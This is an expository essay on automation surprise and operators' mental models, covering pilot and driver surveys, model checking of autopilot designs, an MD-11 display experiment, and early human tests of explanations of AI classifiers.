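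In 1989, the human factors researcher Earl Wiener asked almost 300 Boeing 757 pilots whether they agreed with two statements about the automation. About 55 percent agreed that it still did things that surprised them, and about 30 percent agreed that there were still modes and features they did not understand. When Sarter and Woods repeated the questions with A320 pilots in 1992, the figures were 67 and 40 percent. *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, 1998) cites both surveys. In an Australian survey of 1,268 pilots, published in 1999 and cited by Joshi and colleagues, 61 percent said that the automation still surprised them, and 73 percent had selected a wrong mode by accident.

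Feary and colleagues also surveyed Federal Express pilots who flew the MD-11, a large jet with heavily automated controls, and 203 of them (37 percent) replied. Sixty-four percent said the aircraft at least occasionally slowed down too early during descent or approach. Fifty-eight percent had at least occasionally seen unexplained altitude errors, and 47 percent had seen speed targets they could not predict. Fewer than a quarter thought their training adequately covered the logic that set those speeds.

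These figures show how many pilots have been surprised, but most do not show how often. De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots in *Automation surprise* and estimated an average of three surprises per pilot per year, rarely with serious consequences. The median pilot flew 28 flights a month, so three a year is roughly one surprise in every 110 flights. Albano, Fregnani and Andrade (2022) asked 145 pilots specifically about mode confusion in *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*. The pilots reported an average of about two cases a year, and a third reported none.

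Pilots can report only the surprises they noticed or were told about. In a further analysis of the Dutch survey, *Models of Automation Surprise*, de Boer and Dekker (2017) found that 89 percent of respondents had discovered their latest surprise themselves and that none had learned of it from air traffic control. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, found a different pattern in 234 surprises that US airline crews had reported to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a national database of voluntary incident reports. Controllers detected 20 percent of the problems before the pilots or at the same time, and they were first in 63 percent of the cases where aircraft strayed off course.

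Part of the difference may come from how people report incidents. The American system offers pilots some amnesty, which gives them a reason to report a deviation that a controller has already seen. Vakil warns that this may inflate the number of altitude errors in the database. Neither source can show how often pilots are wrong about the mode and land without finding out.

Drivers of partly automated cars have the same problem, usually with far less training. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 owners of Tesla, General Motors, Ford and Nissan or Infiniti vehicles that could keep themselves centered in a lane. Most owners in every group thought that lane centering stayed on when they steered within the lane. This was true of the Ford and Nissan systems, but the Tesla and General Motors systems in the study turned lane centering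 off whenever the driver steered.

What drivers learn about one car may also be wrong for another. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, compared the manuals of nine brands and found that pressing the brake could turn off different functions depending on the brand and model. In some cars, pressing the accelerator turned off a function only if the driver held it down for a long time. They also asked 838 people, many of whom had never used these functions, who would be in control after the driver of a partly automated car braked. Eighty-seven percent expected the driver to control speed, but only 77 percent expected the driver to steer.

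Some owners do not know that their car has automated functions. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,487 US owners of recent models sold with lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance, as standard. Seventeen percent wrongly believed that their car lacked adaptive cruise control, and 29 percent that it lacked lane keeping. A map of what these functions do would not help owners who do not know that their car has them.

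### Rules, state and attention

An operator can fail to anticipate a system because she does not know its rules, does not know its current state, or is not attending to information she could use. The Tesla and General Motors owners misunderstood the rules. The Strasbourg crew, if the speculation is right, were wrong about the state. A nurse who misses one alarm while three others are sounding may know both the rules and the state but be attending to the other alarms.

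The NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's safety bulletin, *CALLBACK*, makes part of this distinction by separating pilots who are unaware of the current mode from those who are unaware of the functions available in it. Trippe and Mauro go further, arguing that pilots need to know what each mode controls, where it gets its data and targets, and what it will do when it reaches a target. This knowledge is a framework that pilots must keep filling with current information, so they also have to know where to look, look there, and interpret what they see correctly.

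An accident can involve several of these failures. In 1990, an A320 approaching Bangalore was in a descent mode that kept the engines at idle. Vakil reports that the crew commented on the mode and discussed how to disengage it, but did not. Neither pilot seems to have been watching the airspeed as it fell 25 knots below the intended 132. The crew may also have expected the autopilot to add power, as it would have in vertical speed mode. So they may have misunderstood the mode's rules despite knowing its name, or they may have understood the rules but stopped paying attention.

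Experiments can have the same ambiguity. *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, an article about driving automation, notes that researchers often attribute drivers' suitable behavior to awareness of the mode and unsuitable behavior to confusion about it. But a driver who fails to take the wheel may know which mode the car is in and be distracted by a phone.

The best-known attempt to sort incidents by cause used the same American database as Trippe and Mauro. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology searched reports from 1990 to 1994 for words such as "mode" and "capture", found 300 reports, and classified 184 as mode awareness problems. The shares in the table below come from Feary and colleagues. The last column describes what a map of the automation's logic could contribute, and is not from the incident study.

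| Perceived cause | Share of reports | Could a map of the logic help? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in entering data | 46% | Only if the pilot checks the effect of the actual entry |
| Failures, such as a database discrepancy or a hardware fault | 34% | Rarely |
| Missing or not anticipating a mode transition | 20% | With anticipating it, less with noticing it |
| Insufficient knowledge of the avionics | 18% | Yes |
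| Poor coordination between crew members | 14% | Rarely |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because about 30 percent of the reports fell into more than one category. A map could most plausibly help with missing knowledge and unanticipated transitions, which together cover 20 to 38 percent of the reports, depending on how much the two categories overlap. Even that range is a high estimate, since some of the pilots probably knew the transition rule but missed the moment when it applied.

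Data entry mistakes are a different problem, because a pilot who understands the rules perfectly may still enter the wrong altitude, and the aircraft will fly to it. Trippe and Mauro could trace what led to 213 of the surprises they studied, and 140 of these involved pilot error. In 73 of the 140, the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control. More than half of all the surprises came during arrival and approach, when crews are busy and controllers often change their instructions.

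Trippe and Mauro recommend displays that show the path the automation will follow as currently programmed. Such a display needs the same rules as an exact map, but applies them only to the aircraft's present state and the pilot's latest entries. The pilot can see that the line on the screen leads to the wrong place without already suspecting a mistake.

The 18 percent figure may understate how often pilots lack knowledge, because people do not always recognize what they have misunderstood. De Boer and Dekker asked pilots what caused their latest surprise, and nearly two-thirds of the answers included a system malfunction. They interpret this mostly as misunderstanding, since certified aircraft systems seldom fail. That inference probably goes too far, because Trippe and Mauro traced about a quarter of their cases to the automation or another technical system. Some of the Dutch pilots who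 blamed the equipment may have been right.

The Brazilian pilots' answers suggest that even with better knowledge of the modes, pilots would still be confused or surprised in many cases. When asked about their latest mode confusion or surprise, 41 cited high workload, 41 a lack of situational or mode awareness, 31 fatigue, and 30 a lack of knowledge of the modes. The pilots may have misjudged the causes. A tired or overloaded pilot will also find it harder to consult a map.

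### When the map leaves out the mode

To include modes in an exact map, write the system's output as h(x, s), where x is the visible input and s is the current mode. A second function gives the next mode:

next s = t(x, s)

As with the ward alarm's silence button, a map from the input alone is not exact, because the output also depends on the mode. For example, the A320's original panel might show "-32" at a ground speed of 150 knots. The aircraft would then descend at about 850 feet a minute in flight-path-angle mode, but at 3,200 in vertical-speed mode.

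An incomplete map can still seem reliable. Suppose crews use flight path angle mode on 98 of every 100 approaches on which the window reads "-32". A map that leaves out the mode and shows a gentle descent for "-32" will be right 98 times. A pilot who learns it will have good reason to trust it, and will get no warning on the two approaches where it is wrong.

Adding the mode to the map gives "-32" two entries. A pilot who cannot see the mode knows that either descent is possible, which at least gives her a reason to check. She can also infer the mode from the rate of descent. If the window shows "-32" and the aircraft is losing 3,200 feet a minute, it must be in vertical speed mode. The pilots in Johnson and Pritchett's simulator had heard about both modes and could see their rate of descent, yet only one of the twelve identified the mode before the simulation ended.

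Operators can't infer the current mode from a system's output when two modes produce the same output. For example, a silenced ward alarm and a working one are both quiet when every patient is well. A pilot trying to work out the mode from memory would need to have tracked every relevant input since she last knew the mode, including the other pilot's, and any changes the autopilot made by itself.

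She would also need to know t, which even specialists find difficult. Joshi and colleagues used software to find every way that one flight guidance system could enter its basic roll mode, which becomes active when other modes switch off. They started with a list of nineteen ways and ended with twenty-one. People familiar with the specification could not produce the complete list unaided. Feary and colleagues cite a count of 289 rules for choosing targets and control modes in the MD-11's automated vertical guidance. The cockpit did not directly show what the guidance was doing, so pilots had to infer it from several displays.

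An operator with an exact map of all the modes and the rules for moving between them may therefore still be unable to predict the next output unless she can also see which mode the system is in. Showing the mode somewhere in the cockpit may not be enough. Modern airliners display it as a short code at the top of the main flight display, but Albano and colleagues cite a study in which crews typically looked at these codes less than 5 percent of the time. A modification to the A320 made the mode harder to overlook by displaying vertical speed with four digits, so a pilot who looks only at the number can now tell a descent of 3,200 feet a minute from one of 3.2 degrees.

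## Checking a mental model against the system by machine

A computer can go through all 289 of the MD-11's guidance rules, which no pilot can do during an approach. It can compare the rules with a description of what the pilot believes and list the cases where the two lead to different predictions. Designers can then remove those cases, or instructors can teach them, without anyone having to read all the rules.

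In model checking, a computer explores every state a system can reach and tests whether a given condition holds in each. Rushby (2002) gave an example in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, describing both an autopilot and a pilot's mental model of it as state machines, which are lists of states and the events that lead from one state to another. The computer then ran the two side by side through every possible sequence of events.

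### The climb that did not stop

The example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had leveled off at 2,100 feet and received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain entered 5,000 in the altitude window. This armed the altitude capture, which ends a climb at the chosen altitude. The captain also set a climb rate of about 2,000 feet a minute.

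As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the captain pressed a button that made the autopilot hold airspeed instead of climb rate. Three seconds later, the autopilot began to level off by itself. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. The aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and leveled the aircraft off at about 5,500 feet.

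In fact the capture had armed. But the autopilot disarms it on entering the leveling mode, which completes the capture. If the pilot selects a climb mode before the aircraft reaches the target altitude, the autopilot leaves the leveling mode, the capture stays disarmed, and the autopilot no longer limits the climb. The only sign of this in the cockpit was a small window that changed from "ALT" to blank.

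Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, the pitch mode (vertical speed, airspeed, leveling or altitude hold) and whether the capture is armed. He left out actual altitudes and speeds and represented the aircraft's progress toward the chosen altitude with two events, "near" and "arrived".

The pilot's model is simpler and leaves out the leveling mode. The capture is either on or off, the button switches it, and it turns off when the aircraft arrives. The omission need not be a mistake, since a pilot may know about the leveling mode and regard it as a detail of how the capture works.

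To compare the two, Rushby wrote an invariant, a condition that should hold in every state:

pilot believes the capture is on = (capture is armed OR pitch mode is leveling)

The right-hand side is true whenever the autopilot is set to stop the climb. A state exploration program called Murφ searched for a sequence of events that breaks the invariant and found this one:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects the climb to stop | Autopilot set to stop it |
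|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | vertical speed | no | no | no |
| Pilot arms the capture | vertical speed | yes | yes | yes |
| Aircraft comes near the altitude | leveling | no | yes | yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | vertical speed | no | yes | no |

The search took 0.24 seconds on a 400-megahertz desktop computer. Test pilots in a simulator are more realistic than a one-variable mental model, but they can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby cites experience in hardware design, where a complete search of a simplified model usually finds more problems than partial testing of the real system.

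Complete searches also help because a mismatch can stay hidden. The captain's belief became wrong when the wheel turned, but the captain found out only at 5,000 feet. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) gives a small abstract example in which a machine and its user's mental model stop matching at the second input but produce different outputs only at the fourth. An observer who stopped watching after the third input would have concluded that the user understood the machine.

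### Repairs that cause new surprises

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found the altitude capture problem by examining a formal description of the autopilot by hand. They suggested leaving the capture armed until the aircraft enters altitude hold. When Rushby made this change and ran the search again, Murφ found a different mismatch. If the pilot arms the capture and then selects altitude hold, the repaired autopilot disarms the capture while the pilot still believes it is armed. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals, but they had not reported this case.

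Rushby then let altitude hold suspend the capture without disarming it, so that the capture would take effect again when the pilot resumed the climb. The next search found a third mismatch. If the pilot presses the capture button again after the leveling mode has begun, the capture switches off in both the autopilot and the pilot's model, but the aircraft stays in the leveling mode and levels off at the capture altitude anyway. Rushby saw no obvious best solution. For simplicity, he made the button do nothing in the leveling mode, and Murφ found no further errors.

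The final design has seven reachable states. The leveling mode occurs only with the capture armed, and each of the three other pitch modes can occur with it armed or disarmed. A person could check seven states on paper, so the example is better evidence that the method works than that it is needed. The case for using a computer rests on larger systems, and Rushby notes that tools of this kind routinely search tens of millions of states.

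The last repair also assumes an attentive pilot. In the computer's version, pressing the dead button changes neither the autopilot nor the pilot's belief, but a real pilot who pressed it to cancel the capture would have to notice that nothing had happened.

Rushby says he does not know whether his rules match those of a real MD-88. Finding the real rules can take a lot of work. Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, tried to write down every rule for entering and leaving four modes of a Boeing 737 autopilot, and ended up with 44. The operations manual was incomplete and in places wrong, so he also needed a maintenance manual, interviews with instructors and an engineer, and simulator sessions.

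### A pilot who forgets

The pilot in the first searches never loses track of the capture. To model a less reliable pilot, Rushby added an event that can happen at any time and switches the pilot's belief between on and off. Unsurprisingly, Murφ then found many errors.

Next he added a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed, and had the pilot reset her belief to match the light before every action. He also relaxed the test so that the belief had to be right only after the pilot acted, because that is when she needs to predict the consequences. Murφ found no errors under these conditions.

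The result holds for a pilot who checks the light every time. The window in the MD-88 simulator already showed whether the capture was armed, and the captain turned the wheel a tenth of a second after it went blank, too soon for anyone to have read the display and reacted. Crews who look at their mode codes less than 5 percent of the time would often miss a slower change too. The search can show that a display carries enough information, but whether pilots will use it has to be tested in a simulator.

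### How small a mental model can be

A simplified mental model is adequate if it still correctly predicts everything the operator's task requires. In Rushby's final design, one on-or-off belief is adequate for a pilot who needs to know whether the climb will stop, but not for one who also needs to know how steeply the aircraft will climb, because that depends on the pitch mode.

An adequate mental model can be vague. Bredereke and Lankenau point out that a person who knows she can't tell which of two outcomes comes next will not be surprised by either. Someone who dials a telephone number expects either a ringing tone or a busy tone, and the telephone may produce either. She would be surprised only if it did something else, such as ring as if someone were calling her.

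Rushby proposes using adequate models to measure how difficult a system is to operate. If even the simplest model that can track the system needs many states, the system may be too complex for people to operate reliably. Designers could use this measure to check whether a new display or simpler rules would make a smaller model sufficient. He doesn't say how many states are too many, and he gives no experiment that relates the number of states to people's errors, so the measure is best for comparing versions of one design.

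The researchers Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a way to derive small models from the machine instead of guessing them. As Bredereke and Lankenau describe it, Degani and Heymann first combine the machine with a proposed user model and search for three kinds of bad state, which they call error, blocking and augmenting states. The ward alarm with its silence button can illustrate all three:

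- In an error state, the user is wrong about a difference that matters to her task. The nurse thinks the alarm is on when a colleague has silenced it.
- In a blocking state, the machine can make a change that her model leaves out. She thinks the silence lasts until someone ends it, but the alarm comes back after two minutes.
- In an augmenting state, her model includes a change that the machine will not make. She thinks a second press turns the alarm back on, but it restarts the two minutes.

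Degani and Heymann also developed an algorithm that generates a user model and an interface together. It starts with all the machine's states and merges those that the user does not need to tell apart. It can merge two states only if they are equivalent for the user's task and every event she has to follow leads from them to states that it can also merge.

The ward alarm is silent both 30 seconds and 119 seconds after a press, but one second later it is back on in the second case and still silent in the first. A nurse who has to predict when it will come back on therefore needs a separate state for every second on the timer. But if a light stays on while the alarm is silenced, and she only needs to know whether the alarm is working now, two states are enough. How small her model can be depends on the display and the task as well as on the machine.

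Another way to look for small models is to ask experts. *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design* (Crow, Javaux and Rushby, 2000) describes a study for Airbus of "minimal safe mental models". Seven instructors and test pilots considered 268 possible mode changes on the A340. They rated each condition for a change from 1 to 4 by how much it mattered that pilots know it, and Javaux kept the conditions that averaged at least 2.5. Pilots engaging both autopilots at once would need to know about the approach mode, the permitted airspeeds and the two buttons, but not about the limits on pitch and bank.

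The experts agreed on some mode changes and differed widely on others. They made their ratings by recalling incidents and difficult cases, so a danger that none of them had met or heard of could easily be missing from the model. Crow and colleagues therefore proposed having a computer test the experts' models against the autopilot's rules.

### Rules that operators forget

Training may give pilots a nearly complete account of an autopilot, but Javaux argues that they then forget the conditions that almost never make a difference. He calls this frequential simplification. On the 737, pressing the altitude hold switch normally makes the aircraft level off, but it does nothing if the autopilot is following the glide slope, the radio beam that guides the final descent. Pilots seldom want to level off at that stage, so some forget this exception, and instructors see them press the switch repeatedly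 without effect.

A more dangerous case arises when pilots abandon a landing and climb away. The autopilot levels off at the target altitude only if the climb began more than 1,000 feet below it and the stabilizer on the tail was in a suitable position. Both conditions nearly always hold, and some pilots forget them. If either fails, the aircraft keeps climbing. Other rules apply so rarely that pilots forget them altogether, such as the one that makes the autopilot give up a vertical speed target when the airspeed falls too low.

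In inferential simplification, people merge similar rules into one general rule. For example, a pilot may believe that enough force on the control column will disengage any vertical mode. General rules save memory, but they make the exceptions harder to learn and easier to distort.

Javaux also tested whether pilots forget the longest rules. He measured a rule's length by the average number of conditions a pilot must check before she knows whether it applies. If three conditions must all hold and each is as likely to be true as false, the average is 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75, because she can stop at the first false one. He concluded that this measure could not explain the gaps in pilots' knowledge. This is a problem for judging a system only by the size of the smallest adequate model, because a short rule that pilots meet once in a career may be harder to remember than a long one they use on every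 flight.

His informal evidence comes from earlier studies, conversations with instructors and pilots, and some time in the simulator. The instructors estimated from memory how often each rule applied. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, an article about partly automated cars, cites research that seems to conflict with his conclusion, in which drivers' mental models became more accurate the more they used a system. Both could be true, because daily practice corrects beliefs about common situations but gives no feedback about very rare ones.

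*Modeling the Human in Human Factors* (Rushby, 2001) proposed accounting for this kind of forgetting during design. Designers would start with the mental model that the manual teaches and check it against the system. A program would then delete the rarely used rules, merge similar ones and check the reduced model against the system. If the reduced model failed, the designers would change the system until the model passed. An exact description would then help designers make a system that people can predict even after forgetting much of what they learned about it.

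Crow and colleagues show what such a check could find. On the A320, pilots descending steeply toward a runway would set the altitude they would need if they had to abandon the landing, which could be above the aircraft. If they then extended the flaps too early, the maximum permitted speed dropped below the aircraft's speed. As a protection, the autopilot switched to a mode that heads for the selected altitude, and the aircraft began to climb when the pilots expected it to descend. This happened several times in airline service.

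A model with six variables and about ten rules was enough for Murφ to find the problem. When Crow and colleagues added a pilot who had forgotten the rare switch to a climb, Murφ found the same scenario. They then tried a design in which the autopilot stays in its descent mode and reduces the rate of descent, and Murφ found no problem. But they knew about the incidents beforehand, and Airbus had already adopted the second design. Predicting a surprise before anyone had flown the aircraft would be much better evidence.

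Rushby draws a stronger conclusion from the MD-88, A320 and 737 cases that he and others analyzed. He argues that most of the surprises in the literature come from designs so poor that no plausible mental model could represent them accurately. Three cases that researchers picked because pilots had already run into trouble can't establish a claim about most surprises. If he is right, though, giving designers a better account of such systems would do more good than giving it to operators.

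### Rules that no driver could predict

A computer can also look for places where no mental model would be good enough, without assuming anything about what the operator believes. Byrnes and Sturton (2020), in *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, did this for the international standard for adaptive cruise control. They turned the standard into a state machine with seven modes, including one that holds a set speed and one that follows the car ahead. They then had a computer list every violation of four properties that make modes easier to follow.

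| Property | What a violation means for the driver | Violations | Potentially dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism | She cannot predict the next mode even if she knows everything about the current situation | 46 | 24 |
| Consistent behavior | The next mode depends on something she cannot see | 38 | 12 |
| Operator authority | The same action in the same mode can have different results | 8 | 8 |
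| Direct mode changes only | The mode can change when she has done nothing | 24 | 18 |
| Total | | 116 | 62 |

Many of the violations arise because the standard does not specify which event takes priority when two happen at once. Suppose the car is holding a set speed, and the car ahead slows just as the driver presses the cancel button. The standard does not specify whether the system follows the other car or goes to standby. Byrnes and Sturton recommend giving system errors first priority, then the driver's input, then everything else.

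They simulated eight traffic situations with one car ahead and one behind to decide which violations were potentially dangerous. The simulated driver acts on the mode she believes the car is in, then corrects herself after 1.5 seconds. A violation counts as dangerous if her confusion reduces the range of starting conditions from which she can avoid a crash. The cars start only 4.5 meters apart at speeds of up to 40 meters a second, which leaves very little room for error. No real drivers took part, and the 62 cases show where confusion could matter but not how often it would occur.

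Some of the violations are also unavoidable. Adaptive cruise control has to change modes without the driver's input because it is meant to slow down behind another car. Byrnes and Sturton suggest showing that change clearly on a display, and they keep the rule as it is.

The failures of determinism limit what an exact map can do. In those cases the standard permits more than one outcome, so even a driver who had memorized it could not predict what her car would do. The manufacturer has to settle most of these questions when it builds the car, so someone could draw an exact map of one model, but that map would not cover every car that meets the standard.

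### Correcting one belief about the alarm network

The same comparison works for a neural network with an exact map. The computer compares the overseer's rule with the map and finds every input in the domain for which they give different answers.

Suppose an overseer believes that the alarm in the two-unit network sounds whenever x + y exceeds 1. A computer can check her rule against the network's four linear regions one at a time. Her rule is correct throughout three of them. In the fourth, where x exceeds 0.5 and x + y exceeds 1, she expects an alarm everywhere, but the network sounds one only when y exceeds 0.5. Her rule is therefore wrong in the triangle with corners at (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (1, 0.5). The triangle's area is ½ × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5 percent of the square.

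She only needs to add to her rule that the alarm never sounds when y is 0.5 or less. The rule then matches the network everywhere, so she doesn't need the four formulas.

Now suppose a second overseer believes the surrogate rule, that the alarm sounds whenever y exceeds 0.5. She is right on just as much of the square, but her mistakes fill a different triangle. Both overseers would probably get similar scores on a test of random inputs, yet each needs to learn the part of the rule that the other already knows. *How to Answer Why (2020)* makes the general point that the number of correct predictions does not show which error in a person's mental model caused the wrong ones. Comparing an overseer's stated belief with the map identifies that error.

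This illustrative example has unusually convenient numbers. In a larger network, the disagreements could be scattered across thousands of small regions, and a short correction could cover only the most important ones.

When an overseer's belief doesn't match the map, sometimes the network should be corrected instead of the belief. For example, an overseer might expect a collision-avoidance network to turn an aircraft away from an intruder. The ACAS Xu map would show her that this expectation is wrong in the band where the network advised "weak left". But the aircraft should turn away there, so it is better to repair the network, as Sotoudeh and Thakur did.

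Experiments are needed to show whether people predict better after such a correction, but some related research gives reason for hope. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction (2021)* cites a study of a cooperative word-guessing game in which people tended to revise their mental models when they met anomalies. An instructor could deliberately present such an anomaly by choosing a point inside the triangle. *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits (2021)* builds on evidence that people learn about a system just by seeing its outputs for a variety of inputs, and examines whether some examples teach them more than others. *From Use to Oversight (2026)* cites an experiment in which people formed more accurate mental models of a music recommender after learning how it worked, though the explanation was general and did not target particular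 mistakes.

Correcting one belief about a network could also change how much an overseer relies on it overall. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior (2023)* found that people with more detailed mental models of how an AI performed were more likely to rely on it in general. An overseer who learns about the triangle might trust the network more everywhere, including on inputs where it is wrong.

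### Beliefs nobody has measured

In all these comparisons, researchers or designers supply the mental model. Rushby defends this by pointing out that a plausible belief is enough to find designs that make errors likely, which is the aim. A pilot's actual beliefs matter more when the aim is to correct them. If the overseer of the alarm network believes that only y matters, a correction designed for someone who believes in x + y will repeat what she already thinks and won't fix her mistake.

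Finding out what a particular person believes about a system is difficult. Bredereke and Lankenau note that people keep learning and forgetting, so their mental models do not stay fixed. During a task, a person also concentrates on the part of her knowledge that she thinks is relevant. Interviewing a pilot in a quiet room may therefore produce a better model than the one she uses on a busy approach.

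Rushby's method also leaves out most failures of memory and attention. The forgetful pilot can misremember one fact, but she never recalls the wrong mental model or is too busy to look at the light. Bredereke and Lankenau cite a further criticism by Hourizi and Johnson, who argue that people tend to notice evidence for the mode they already believe in and overlook other evidence. The pilots in Johnson and Pritchett's simulator who asked for speed brakes fit that description. Their briefing had covered both modes, so a computer comparing the briefing with the autopilot's rules might have found nothing to correct.

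## Does an exact account improve prediction?

An exact description of a system can help designers remove its worst surprises even if no operator sees the description. The argument for exact maps also depends on a stronger claim, that a correct account of a system helps its overseers predict what it will do. Feary and colleagues came closest to testing that claim with the MD-11, the jet whose pilots they had surveyed. They built a training course and a cockpit display from an exact description of the vertical guidance software, then measured how well airline pilots could predict what the autopilot would do next.

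### Eight names for 289 rules

The MD-11's existing display described vertical guidance in two parts. One showed whether the autopilot was controlling airspeed by raising or lowering the nose ("PITCH") or with the engines ("THRUST"). The other showed how it was controlling altitude, for example by descending with the engines at idle ("IDLE"). The combination of "PITCH" and "IDLE" could stand for more than three behaviors.

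Two of these behaviors occur in descents that have not gone to plan. In one, the aircraft has had to stay high for too long, so the autopilot flies about 10 knots below the maximum speed to get back to its planned path as soon as possible. In the other, the planned path is too steep, so the autopilot holds its speed until the path becomes shallower. On the existing display, the two differed only in the target speed, such as 355 or 340 knots. The new display showed "LATE DESCENT" for the first and "DESCENT OVERSPEED" for the second.

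Six more names covered climb, cruise, normal descent, early descent, level flight during a climb, and level flight during a descent. The software applied all 289 of its guidance rules to choose a name, so each name worked much like a label for a decision region. The pilot could see which region the aircraft was in, but not where that region ended.

Twenty-seven MD-11 pilots took part, nine in each of three randomly assigned groups. The baseline group had no extra training and flew with the existing display. The training group spent up to two hours the night before on a laptop course about vertical guidance, which covered how to work out the aircraft's behavior from the existing display. The display group took the same course with pictures of the new display, then flew with the new display.

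Each pilot flew from Portland to Seattle in a simulator that did not move, and left the guidance fully automatic for as long as possible. The experimenters stopped the flight at eight points and asked the pilot what the aircraft was doing, what it would do after a given change, such as a clearance to climb to 31,000 feet, and where its speed and altitude targets came from. The pilot also moved printed strips in a template to show what the display would read next.

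| Measure | Training and new display | Training only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next display reading | 91% | 86% | 79% |
| Quiz on the next situation | 83% | 77% | 61% (79% in the main text) |
| Quiz on the current situation, correct answers out of 21 | 19.2 | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Average hours flown on the MD-11 | 604 | 1,022 | 1,672 |

The main text gives the baseline group's score on the next-situation quiz as 79 percent, but this looks like an error. An appendix gives the group's average as 14.67 correct answers out of 24, or 61 percent, and the results for the separate stops add up to the same total. Feary and colleagues also write that the training group outscored the baseline group on every measure, which is true only with the lower figure. If the lower figure is right, the group given only training scored 16 points above the baseline group on this quiz, not two points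 below.

Even so, the differences between the training and baseline groups were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with nine pilots in each group. But the display group did significantly better than the baseline group at predicting both the next display reading and the next situation.

Part of that advantage may come from how the experimenters collected the answers. To build the next reading, pilots in the display group chose one behavior name, which the experimenters counted twice, while the other pilots had to choose two mode words. The quiz also used the new display's behavior names, so pilots with the old display had to translate what they saw into those names. The baseline pilots had not taken the course that taught the translation.

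The groups' unequal experience probably reduced the display group's lead. Pilots in that group had flown the MD-11 for the fewest hours, and Feary and colleagues suggest that the lead might have been larger if the groups had been equally experienced.

### Exactness or compression?

None of the pilots had to learn all 289 rules. Those with the new display saw one short name that was always correct, and they may have predicted better because the name was correct, because it was short, or both.

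A description's exactness and length can vary independently. For the ward alarm, a printed table of all 11,781 readings would be exact and long, while the original two-part rule is exact and short. The nurse's rule that the alarm sounds below 88 is approximate and short, and a table with a few hundred misprints would be approximate and long. An experimenter could give each description to a different group of nurses and measure how much exactness and shortness each contribute to prediction. Feary's experiment had no group with a short but inaccurate display, or with the full set of rules, so it cannot separate the effects of exactness and shortness.

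The old display shows that a short description is not enough. Its two-word descriptions were accurate, but it used the same words for situations that pilots needed to tell apart. Degani and Heymann's algorithm would not have allowed this. The designers of the new display grouped the software's rules by the goal they served, and an exact description of the software helped them find behaviors that the old display did not distinguish. The exact description may therefore have helped pilots indirectly, by helping the designers choose good groups.

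Results on the individual quiz questions suggest that the course and the display helped in different ways. The display group correctly predicted the next behavior at an average of 6.2 of the eight stops, the training group at 6.0 and the baseline group at 4.8. For the source of the next speed target, the averages were 6.1, 6.2 and 4.8. On these two questions, the display added almost nothing to the pilots' gains from the course.

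The display group did better than the training group on two other questions. On average, its pilots identified the source of the next altitude target at 7.7 of eight stops, compared with 6.3, and named the aircraft's current behavior at 6.7 of seven stops, compared with 5.6. These results are roughly what we would expect if the course taught pilots the rules and the display showed them the current state, but groups of nine are too small to establish this.

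The new names also did not directly show whether the autopilot was controlling speed with the nose or the engines, and several pilots wanted that information. One wrote that controlling speed with the nose can cause tail strikes, in which the tail hits the runway, and that pilots must understand when the autopilot is doing this. The eight names may have been adequate for the quiz but not for everything a pilot has to do. Feary and colleagues thought the missing information would be easy to put back.

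### Early tests with AI models

Researchers studying machine learning later ran similar tests with explanations of classifiers. Most of these explanations were local.

In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model labeled movie reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward simulation test, the students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new ones again, so the change in their scores measured the explanations' effect.

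Only two of twenty comparisons showed a clear improvement, and chance alone would produce about one. The approximate method LIME raised scores on the income records by 11 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 2 to 20). A method that compares each case to a similar known one raised scores in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points (about 1 to 18). If the LIME result is real, people can benefit from an explanation that is only approximately right.

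The explanation most like a map showed a path across the model's decision boundary by listing a series of small edits to one case that ended in a different output. It raised scores by about 5 points on the income records and lowered them by about 2 on the reviews, but neither change was distinguishable from zero.

One movie review shows why a single path may not help much. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The students had to predict its rating after someone changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid". The path had crossed the boundary by changing "bittersweet" to "sappy", "form" to "link" and "rich" to "unique", so it was hard to tell whether the edited review would cross it too. Another method, Anchor, gave a rule that applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't cover the edited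 review. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct. An exact map would have covered the edited review, but nobody could read a map of every possible sentence.

Combining explanation methods did not clearly help either. Students rated Hase and Bansal's combination of four methods among the best, but it raised scores on the income records by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that students predicted better when they had rated an explanation highly. But the confidence intervals were wide, so the experiment may have missed benefits from some of the methods. Some students also reported trouble remembering what they had learned when they had to predict.

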